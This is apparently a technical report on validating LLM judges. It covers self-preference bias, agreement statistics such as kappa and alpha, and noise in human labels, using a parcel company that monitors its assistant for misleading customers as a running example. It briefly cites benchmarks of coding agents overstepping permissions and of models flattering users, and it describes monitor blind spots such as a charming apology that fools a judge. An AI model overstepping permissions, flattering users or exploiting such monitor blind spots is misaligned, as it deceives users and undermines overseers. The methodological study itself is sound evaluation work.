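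The study also shows how a panel can hide self-preference, since a judge that helps set the reference will seem closer to it. The HealthBench panel included GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and that model's ratio as a judge was 1.00. When Pombal and colleagues removed it from the panel, its ratio rose to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to remove quality differences before the judging starts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval tasks. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs that did not, always in both orders. The measure is

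bias = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (share in which it picks a preselected answer by another model in both orders)

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Seven of the 20 models had trouble picking the better answer even when it was much better, so their results mean little.

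As defined, the baseline corrects for position flips but not for a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting it removes both. The baseline treats each answer in a pair as the preselected one in turn, so it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. That share is the same whether the judge favors markdown or penalizes it. If LongCat writes in a style that it would also reward in other models, the measure will count that taste as self-preference.

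The matching is also imprecise. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66, and human experts agreed with the automatic "equal" and "unequal" labels on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set. When scores are this noisy, answers from a generally better model will tend to be slightly better than their matches. This cannot explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's result, because its answers were among the better ones and it still chose against them.

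Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for its own work also varied by task. It had no clear preference on HealthBench, with a ratio of 0.93, but on LiveCodeBench it passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models.

### Is the remaining bias large enough to matter?

There is a strong case that the early figures for self-preference were an artefact. Most of the apparent self-preference arose because the judges' own answers were better or because the judges could not tell good answers from bad ones. With better controls, many judges show no bias or a bias against their own work. Chae and colleagues found no shared preference in unlabelled material that contained no prose.

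Some preference remains, however, and guessing cannot explain all of it. In Awuni and colleagues' results, the other three judges gave Gemma's answers 45.9% support. Guessing would have moved Gemma's own figure toward 50%, but Gemma gave its answers 54.3%. The evidence for Yi is weaker, because guessing alone could have raised support for its answers from 42.1% to 49.7%.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that newer models consistently favoured their own answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about a tenth of a place.

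About an eighth of the 1.22 places comes from the formula. When a judge moves its own answer up, the other answers move down, so the models that wrote them seem to favour themselves more. Differences in skill could inflate the figure further. If a strong model ranks accurately while others partly guess, the others will rank its good answers closer to the middle, and it will seem to favour itself. A weak model that guesses will also seem to favour itself, because it will rank its own poor answers closer to the middle. The study has no equivalent of the evaluator quality baseline to measure this effect.

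The remaining preference may come from familiarity, though it affects a ranking in the same way whatever its cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the words of their own family's answers more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found that adjusting for predictability did not remove self-preference in their data, but that on LiveCodeBench self-preference appeared only for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

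Even a small advantage can change the order of closely ranked models. Suppose model A should lose 40% of its comparisons with a baseline model but, as the judge, has a bias of 4 points in its own favour on those items. Its win rate rises by 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 points, which is more than the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in a snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family effect of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps in that snapshot.

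On HealthBench, GPT-5 leads the second-placed model by 8.2 points in the panel's scores, so judging itself would widen its lead without changing the winner. But nine of the 11 gaps between neighbours are smaller than the 4.6 extra points GPT-5 gives itself, so a model in the middle of the table could gain several places from the same bonus. Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge, would distort the ranking far more. It gives itself 10.9 extra points and GPT-5 12.5 too few, which would lift Gemma from tenth place to about fifth and drop GPT-5 from first to about fourth. Some of that is poor judgment, but Gemma 3 4B also overrates the two larger Gemma models, by 8.5 and 5.8 points. A company that uses one of its own models to judge records of another model's behaviour could face a similar family effect.

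## Measuring agreement between judges and people

A validation study compares a judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Its result depends on which transcripts the researchers sample, what the reviewers can see, and which statistic summarises the agreement.

### Running a validation study

Suppose the parcel company wants to check a judge that flags conversations in which an assistant misled a customer. It starts by drawing a random sample from the conversations the judge will score in practice. If it checked only the flagged ones, it would find false alarms but no missed violations. When some kinds of conversation are rare, the company can sample each kind separately. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots react when a user disputes their answer, drew 320 responses this way, covering every model, domain and type of challenge. If violations make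 up a larger share of the sample than of the full collection, the company has to reweight the sample before quoting an overall rate.

Reviewers then label the sample using the judge's own instructions, without seeing its verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, also shuffled their items so that the annotator could not tell which experimental condition each came from. *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark built on the writings of single authors, used both blind and open labelling. One annotator independently scored 200 items from 0 to 3, and these scores correlated with the judge's at 0.78. For two narrower measures, the annotator saw the judge's individual decisions and marked each "agree" or "disagree", which gave agreement rates of 91.2% and 88.4%. These two rates are probably too high, because people who have just read a plausible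 verdict may accept it even if they would have reached a different one alone.

At least part of the sample needs two or more reviewers, because the company also has to know how often people agree with each other.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty, commonly with the bootstrap. This method draws a new sample of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The company should resample whole transcripts, not single verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a judge with human graders on 819 yes/no decisions about chemistry exam answers, but those decisions came from only 121 answers. Misreading one answer can cause several errors, so the paper's intervals, which treat the decisions as independent, may be too narrow.

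### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It ignores how much agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of verdicts but assigned them to items at random. Suppose the reviewers flag 5 of 100 transcripts and the judge flags 5, including 2 that the reviewers flagged.

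| | People flag | People pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 2 | 3 |
| Judge passes | 3 | 92 |

The two agree on 94 transcripts. By chance, both would flag a transcript 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.37. A judge that never flagged anything would have a higher agreement rate, 95%, but a kappa of zero.

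Kappa is unstable when it depends on so few transcripts. With three flags in common it would be 0.58, and with only one it would be 0.16. The judge caught two of the five violations, and a 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 12% to 77%. For a rare behaviour, these raw counts are more informative to the company than any single coefficient.

Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is, even if the judge's skill stays the same. For example, a judge that catches 90% of violations and correctly passes 90% of clean transcripts can have a different kappa on two sets of transcripts if violations are more common in one set.

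| Violations per 1,000 transcripts | Agreement | Kappa | Share of the judge's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.14 | 8% |

With 10 violations per 1,000 transcripts, the judge catches 9 and wrongly flags 99 clean transcripts. The low kappa reflects a real problem for anyone who has to act on the flags, but it does not mean the judge has become worse at reading transcripts. Kappas from two datasets are hard to compare unless the behaviour is about equally common in both.

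In Autorubric's chemistry grading, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human grader on 27 of 29 answers for several criteria. Kappa was 0.85 for one of these criteria, 0.47 for another and 0.00 for a third. Nearly every student satisfied the third, so a judge could reach 93% agreement by passing everyone. On a criterion for partially explaining a concept, agreement was 15.6% and kappa was −0.39. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce, which usually suggests that the judge and the human read the instructions differently. The exam had a separate criterion for a full explanation, and the graders may have treated "full" and "partial" as alternatives, while the judge gave credit for both.

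Researchers disagree about what to do when labels are this uneven. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa because positive verdicts were likely to be rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason, since kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high. It reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two categories, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, and AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer. Neither solves the company's problem, because a judge that never flags anything scores higher (0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1) than the judge that found two of the five violations (0.88 and 0.93).

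*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports kappas for Gemini 3 Flash that range from 0.85 for one type of violation to −0.02 for another. It attributes the values near zero largely to the rarity of violations. Rarity is only part of the reason, because the judge's errors also lower kappa. If people flag one run in 100 and the judge flags a different one, agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01, but the judge has missed the only violation. The study also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, so some errors probably occur because events are hard to track over a long log.

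Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. The boundaries are arbitrary and don't depend on how common the behaviour is. In the parcel company's sample, one shared flag rates as slight agreement, two as fair, and three as moderate. Papers also use different boundaries. The psychosis study describes a kappa of 0.68 as substantial, while Rao and Callison-Burch set the threshold for "substantial" at 0.70, so their citation judge's 0.67 falls below it.

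### Scores on a scale

On a ten-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as the same failure as a 1 against a 10. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. With the usual quadratic weights, it is

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap on the same transcript) / (average squared gap after shuffling the judge's scores)

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, but its denominator is the average squared gap between two scores drawn at random from all raters' pooled scores. It works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with unordered categories if every mismatch counts as a gap of 1. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha is usually close to kappa but falls below it when the raters use the categories in different proportions. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.289 and an alpha of 0.257 for Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strong preference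 for one slot.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Adding a constant to one set of scores changes neither. For example, if the reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge scores every transcript exactly 2 points lower than they do, both correlations are 1, even though the judge is a full standard deviation below the reviewers.

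| Statistic | Value for a judge that is always 2 points too harsh |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared gaps) | 0.60 |
| Average signed error | −2.0 |

With a pass mark of 7, this judge would fail every transcript that the reviewers gave a 7 or an 8. Yet its correlation with the reviewers' scores is perfect, and its weighted kappa counts as "substantial" on the 1977 scale. Only the signed error, the judge's score minus the human score, shows both the size and the direction of the problem.

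A milder version appears in Autorubric's chatbot test. Gemini 3 Flash's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores but averaged 0.17 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched the reference exactly on 38% to 58% of items and came within one level on 85% to 93%. A language model wrote the reference labels, so the test shows how these statistics can diverge but is weaker evidence of whether the judge is lenient by human standards.

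Two groups of raters can have similar correlations but different rates of exact agreement. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three AI judges rated the stance of 199 texts. The average correlation was 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of judges, but pairs of people gave identical ratings 54.5% of the time, compared with 64.8% for pairs of judges. One of the three people used the middle of the scale more than the others, which lowers exact agreement much more than correlation.

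Researchers also apply rank correlation to whole targets, such as models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 26 models by how often they showed harmful social behaviour, such as flattery or claiming human experiences. Replacing the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro produced rankings that had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the original. This is good evidence that the order does not depend on the choice of judge, but weak evidence about the violation rates themselves, because a judge that halved every model's rate would leave the ranking unchanged.

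### 85% agreement with a kappa of 0.5

Norman and colleagues found a large gap between percent agreement and kappa for all 21 judges. On MT-Bench, agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. They call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because a verdict can be A, B or tie.

This explanation does not fit the arithmetic, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement were one third. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) report similar figures in *KoAGE*, where a judge graded definitions of new Korean words as exact, partial or wrong. The judge agreed with a human rater 81% of the time, and kappa was 0.72.

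Ties probably explain the rest of the gap between the agreement figure and kappa. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie. If kappa left them out too, only two human verdicts would remain, chance agreement would be about one half, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa would be about 0.70 rather than the published 0.511. The published values make sense only if kappa includes ties. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini matched people on about 67% of all pairs, compared with 84.9% when ties are left out. Norman and colleagues do not state how their kappa treats ties, but Zheng and colleagues found a similar drop for GPT-4 in 2023, from 85% without ties to 66% with them. By this estimate, about half of Gemini's 34-point gap comes from including ties and half from the correction for chance.

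The paper also has the effect of balance backwards. It claims that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it. Two raters who each use three labels equally often agree by chance 33% of the time. With two equally common labels the figure is 50%, and with two labels split 90 to 10 it is 82%. For a given set of items,

agreement − kappa = (1 − pₒ) × pₑ / (1 − pₑ)

The gap therefore grows with chance agreement and shrinks as the judge makes fewer errors. On RewardBench it averaged only about 10 points, mostly because judges made fewer errors and there were no ties. Norman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to imbalanced labels, but they had shuffled the answers so that the preferred one was equally likely to be in either slot. Chance agreement should then be about one half, and the gap should roughly equal the judge's error rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was wrong on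 4.4% of items and had a gap of 5.9 points.

A kappa of 0.5 on MT-Bench is not necessarily poor. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that human experts agreed with each other on 66% of comparisons in an MT-Bench sample, with a kappa of 0.49 (Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two raters). The best judges agree with the human labels about as well as the experts agree with one another. The limited agreement between experts also narrows the differences between judges' scores. The gap between the highest and lowest judge kappas is 0.14 on MT-Bench but 0.60 on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team that validated it only on MT-Bench could badly misjudge its ability to spot errors.

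### Human agreement as a yardstick

What counts as a reasonable kappa depends on the task, so many studies compare the judge–human kappa with the human–human kappa on the same items. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) did this for 54 judges. Three experts and each judge scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801.

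A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 judges passed. Han and colleagues then averaged each judge's kappa with the three experts and converted it to a z-score:

z = (judge's kappa − mean human–human kappa) / standard deviation of the human–human kappas

Han and colleagues classified 23 judges with z between −1 and 1 as "human-like" and four with z above 1 as "super-consistent". The other nine passed the correlation test but agreed too little with the experts. The paper gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points too low throughout, which could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

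The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair among the three experts. The top group would contain 18 judges if z had to be within 0.5 of zero, and 33 if the limit were 1.96. The published z-scores also don't match the stated baseline of 0.801. A judge with a kappa of 0.798 is below that baseline but has a z-score of +0.61. The scores are consistent with a human average near 0.78. The paper describes this average as varying with the judge in the group but does not explain it.

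An AI judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other without having better judgment than a careful person. Suppose three reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes/no questions. Any two of them would agree on 82% of the questions, but a judge that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge that shared a bias with all three would also agree with them often, because agreement rates don't distinguish shared errors from correct verdicts.

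A judge can also agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, as measured by kappa, and still apply the categories differently. In the study of disputed answers, human coders and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, recorded whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, and the paper suggests that the distinction is hard. But where the two people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. A third person with the same understanding of the categories should have matched them far more often. When the researchers merged the four outcomes into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, the figure rose to 85.2%. The judge seems to recognise whether the chatbot kept its claim but to apply the finer categories differently from people.

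### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues replace the comparison of kappas with a direct question: would the judge represent the group as well as one of its members? Their test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows for categorical labels:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
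2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
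4. Repeat for every annotator and correct for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The size of the allowance, ε, can decide whether a judge passes. Suppose that, on 100 transcripts, the judge aligns better than a reviewer on 6, the reviewer aligns better on 16, and they tie on 78. Counting ties for both, the judge's rate is 84% and the reviewer's is 94%. With ε at 0.2, the judge clearly wins this comparison, and it passes the test if the comparisons with the other two reviewers come out the same way. With ε at 0.1, the adjusted rates are equal and the judge fails. A judge that passes can therefore be somewhat worse than a person but cheap enough to be worth using.

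The 2025 experiments covered six models, all since superseded, and ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt. GPT-4o aligned at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of MT-Bench items, but it did not win a single comparison. This may be partly because the items had about two annotators each, so leaving one out often left a single person as the reference. Disagreement among the remaining people also makes the test less likely to reach significance, so failing it does not prove that a judge is worse than a person.

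*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement among these mixed labels is not meaningfully lower than among human labels alone. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Models passed in roughly half of the real datasets and settings, and the result depended mainly on the task.

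Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always copies the majority vote. Such a judge would pass with a perfect score even if the majority had the same bias on every item.

### Equal agreement, unequal bias

The parcel company now has 100 labelled transcripts from each of its two assistants, targets A and B. The reviewers found violations in 30 transcripts from each. Judge V and Judge W each disagree with the reviewers on 20 of the 200 transcripts. For each target, Judge V misses five violations and wrongly flags five clean transcripts. Judge W makes no errors on target A but misses 20 violations by target B.

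| | People | Judge V | Judge W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, target A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Violation rate, target B | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Agreement with people | – | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | – | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Judge V gives the right answer, that the assistants are equally bad. Judge W makes target B look three times as safe as target A. Their agreement rates are identical and their kappas differ by 0.02, so a validation study that reported only these figures would treat the two judges as interchangeable. The difference appears in the signed error for each target:

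signed error = (false alarms − missed violations) / number of transcripts

Judge V's error is zero for both targets, while Judge W's is zero for A and −20 points for B. With 100 transcripts per target, the 95% margin is about 8 points for Judge W's error on B and 6 points for each of Judge V's errors, so a small bias could go unnoticed.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, found one-sided errors when it compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human ones. The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time, a kappa of 0.74. But of all the answers, it rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to people. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but lacked detail, so a target with a terser style would probably lose more points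 than a more detailed one.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), the judges' errors depended on which model's answers they were judging. The judges agreed with two human annotators at kappas of about 0.8, close to the agreement between the humans. But both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The paper describes this as leniency toward the strongest models. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so using both would remove only some of the errors.

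Rao and Callison-Burch's citation study shows how to trace disagreements to a feature of the input. Their judge sorted incorrect citation details into fabricated, partially correct and substituted from another paper. On 521 details, it agreed with a human annotator 80.4% of the time. The judge labelled 158 details as fabricated and 265 as partially correct, compared with the annotator's 112 and 312. Most of the extra "fabricated" labels came from one field, the type of publication. The judge treated every wrong type as a fabrication, but the annotator gave partial credit when the wrong type was related to the correct one. This difference accounted for 37 of the 102 disagreements. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute another 29 to the treatment of preprint and published identifiers as different papers, although at most 16 of the disagreements in their results table could be of that kind.

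They call the direction of these errors conservative and note that using the human labels would change overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The change is small mainly because all three labels describe incorrect details. The effect on the fabrication count is much larger. In this sample, the judge's count is 41% higher than the annotator's.

The study also cites its kappa as evidence that the judge, a Gemini model, did not favour citations written by another Gemini model. An overall kappa cannot show this, as the case of Judge W demonstrates. The ranking of the three models stayed the same when the researchers used only the details that a simple program could check, which is better evidence. AuthTrace checks more directly whether the disagreements favoured any one system, and reports that they did not.

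A validation study should therefore report signed errors separately for each target and for each feature that might sway the judge. The parcel company could compare transcripts with and without an apology. If the judge missed 15% of violations in transcripts with an apology and 5% in those without, the company would have reason to test the apology's effect with a counterfactual edit. The human labels show how much such errors change each target's measured violation rate.

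## How noisy the human labels are

When the parcel company computes a judge's signed error, it counts every mismatch with its reviewers as the judge's mistake. But some mismatches are the reviewers' mistakes, and others occur because careful people disagree about what honesty requires.

### Why people disagree

Suppose target B tells a customer that a parcel is "probably lost" when the database lists it as lost. One reviewer flags the reply as misleading and another passes it. The table gives four possible reasons for the disagreement.

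| Source of disagreement | Example | Effect of adding similar reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A tired reviewer overlooked the database entry | Errors mostly cancel out |
| Unclear instructions | The guide doesn't define "misleading", so one reviewer counts vague wording and the other counts only false statements | The vote settles on the more common reading, which may not be the one the company meant |
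| Lack of expertise | One reviewer doesn't know what the "lost" status means | The vote repeats the mistake if most reviewers make it |
| Difference of view | Both understand the case but disagree about whether softening bad news is dishonest | The company learns the size of the split more precisely, but the split remains |

If each reviewer independently answers 10% of yes/no questions wrong, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. But adding reviewers can increase errors when most of them share a misunderstanding. If 60% of reviewers misread the guide in the same way, a majority of three is wrong on the affected transcripts 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

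Merging categories and checking whether agreement improves can reveal unclear instructions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the study of how chatbots respond to disputed answers, two experts had a kappa of 0.54 when they chose among four outcomes for the original claim. Kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged the four outcomes into two, keeping the claim and dropping it. Much of the disagreement was therefore within the merged pairs, mainly over whether a chatbot had kept its claim unchanged or softened it. A clearer guide might settle that disagreement.

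AI judges and human raters are sometimes given different tasks. SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries, is often used to test judges. Its raters compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues found papers that had judges score one summary at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and then correlated those scores with the original ratings.

### How label errors affect agreement

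Let h be a reviewer's accuracy, j the judge's accuracy, and s the share of items that both get wrong. On a yes/no question two wrong answers always match, so

agreement = (both right) + (both wrong) = (h + j − 1 + s) + s = h + j − 1 + 2s

If their errors are independent, s is (1 − h)(1 − j). The table extends the earlier example, in which a reviewer is right 90% of the time and "yes" and "no" are equally common.

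| Compared with this reviewer | Accuracy | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 90% | 0.80 |
| A second reviewer, or an equally good judge | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| A weaker judge | 80% | 74% | 0.48 |

If a judge's errors are independent of this reviewer's, the two can agree at most 90% of the time, so an unexplained shortfall of 10 points may come entirely from errors in the reviewer's labels.

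The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. In MT-Bench, human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time. If errors were independent, the experts would be about 89% accurate and GPT-4 about 94% accurate. This assumes that each comparison has a right answer and that GPT-4 isn't especially likely to make the same mistakes as the experts.

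If a judge's errors are not independent of reviewers' errors, the judge can match or beat the human–human baseline and still be less accurate than a person. Suppose 10% of the company's transcripts contain a misleading reply with a charming apology. The apology fools 70% of reviewers and always fools the judge, and there are no other mistakes. Reviewers are then 93% accurate and the judge 90%. Two reviewers agree on 95.8% of transcripts, but the judge agrees with a reviewer on 97%, because it always gives the most common human answer, even when that answer is wrong. Such shared errors are plausible, since people and judges have some of the same biases, such as giving more credit to text labelled as human.

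In the study of disputed answers, one category recorded whether the chatbot kept authority for itself, passed it to an outside expert or yielded to the user. The judge agreed with the first human expert more closely (kappa 0.78) than the second expert did (kappa 0.56). The judge may have applied the category more accurately than the second expert, or it may have shared the first expert's particular reading of it. The two figures also come from samples of different sizes, 320 and 100 responses.

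Label errors distort a judge's measured miss rate more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain violations and reviewers mislabel 10% of the violations and 10% of the clean transcripts. They will flag 45 real violations and 95 clean transcripts. A perfect judge will appear to miss 95 of the 140 "violations", or 68%. Before the company concludes that its judge misses violations, it should have someone recheck the transcripts that reviewers flagged and the judge did not.

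### Experts and crowds

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined whether the choice of annotators changes the result. The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. Jha first looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the members of each group agreed with each other, so there were no split votes to resolve. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting ties as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 similar MT-Bench items, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

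These figures do not show that expertise caused the difference, because two pairs of people from the same group would also sometimes contradict each other. If 80% of a group preferred one of the two answers on each item, two unanimous pairs drawn from that group would choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Ordinary disagreement is large in this dataset, where the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of all comparisons.

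The rankings give better evidence that experts and crowdworkers differ. When crowdworkers replaced experts, the changes in the six models' win rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. By a rough calculation, independent random disagreements would produce shifts of about 1 point over that many comparisons. So some of the difference is probably systematic, although each annotator's habits may affect many comparisons and add to the noise.

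Neither dataset's ranking changed when Jha switched groups, but this was partly luck. Two neighbouring models in MultiPref were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. Jha estimates that the chance of a change in ranking would be 86% for ten evenly spaced models and almost 100% for twenty, given the same shifts and the same overall spread of win rates.

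Jha also ran three open-weight judges on a sample of 2,500 comparisons and kept those on which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. A team could therefore raise its reported agreement by several points just by hiring crowd workers instead of experts.

The cause of this lean is unclear. If the crowd's labels contained fewer random errors, any competent judge would match them more often, and a more accurate judge would show a larger gap. Jha found the smallest gap in the judge with the fewest order reversals and so withdrew this explanation. But the confidence intervals for the three gaps overlap widely, so the trend is weak evidence against it. Alternatively, the judges may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but Jha has not tested this.

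In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared crowd labels with their own careful labels. Crowdworkers read a scenario and two messages that an AI agent might send for a user, and marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed. After committing to an answer, they saw an automatically generated list of the details in each message and could correct oversights. On 60 messages from 30 scenarios, agreement between the crowd majority and the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions.

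Independent errors cannot easily explain why the crowdworkers' majority labels for leaks had a kappa of only 0.62 with the researchers' labels. Individual crowdworkers agreed with each other on 78.4% of leak labels, which would make each about 88% accurate if their errors were independent. A majority of three would then be right about 96% of the time and have a kappa of about 0.9 with a perfect reference, far above 0.62 even with an error margin of about 0.2. Either the crowdworkers shared some errors, or the researchers' labels also contain errors or reflect a different view of privacy. If the researchers' labels were only as accurate as one crowdworker's, the expected kappa would be about 0.7, close to the observed 0.62.

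Crowdworkers agreed less about omissions, with a kappa of only 0.12. Tamber and colleagues attribute this largely to the low base rate, since people marked omissions in only 16.5% of cases. But the same figures imply that when one person marked an omission, a second did too only about 27% of the time. The crowdworkers had not seen the agent's tool records or stored memories, so they judged omissions mostly by comparing the two messages. A detail missing from both messages would have been hard to notice, and adding more crowdworkers would not have solved that problem.

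### One expert or most experts

Experts are not a uniform standard either. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and collected rates of agreement between AI judges and experts from 13 of them. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The 13 studies used different tasks, numbers of categories and ways of combining expert opinions, so the median does not estimate how accurate AI judges are in medicine.

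A judge's agreement score can depend heavily on which human reference it is compared with. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), a study included in the review, had four medical experts compare 246 pairs of summaries and choose either summary or a tie. All four agreed on an average of only 19.2% of pairs. GPT-4's agreement with the experts was 83% when it had to match at least one of them, but 51% when it had to match the majority.

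When the experts disagreed, they gave at least two of the three possible answers, so it was easy to match at least one of them. If no expert abstained, a judge that guessed at random would do so on 60% to 87% of pairs, depending on how often all three answers appeared. The 83% match rate is not evidence of skill on its own. Guessing would match a majority verdict about a third of the time, so matching it 51% of the time is some evidence of skill.

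### How disputed items flatter a judge

When two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes/no question, any judge will agree with exactly one of them. A perfect judge and a coin toss both score 50% on such items. The more of these items a validation set contains, the closer the scores of good and bad judges will be.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect by grouping items by how many people agreed. One of its datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item has five human labels, and the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled it 20 times. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

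| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Judge's majority with human majority | Judge with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
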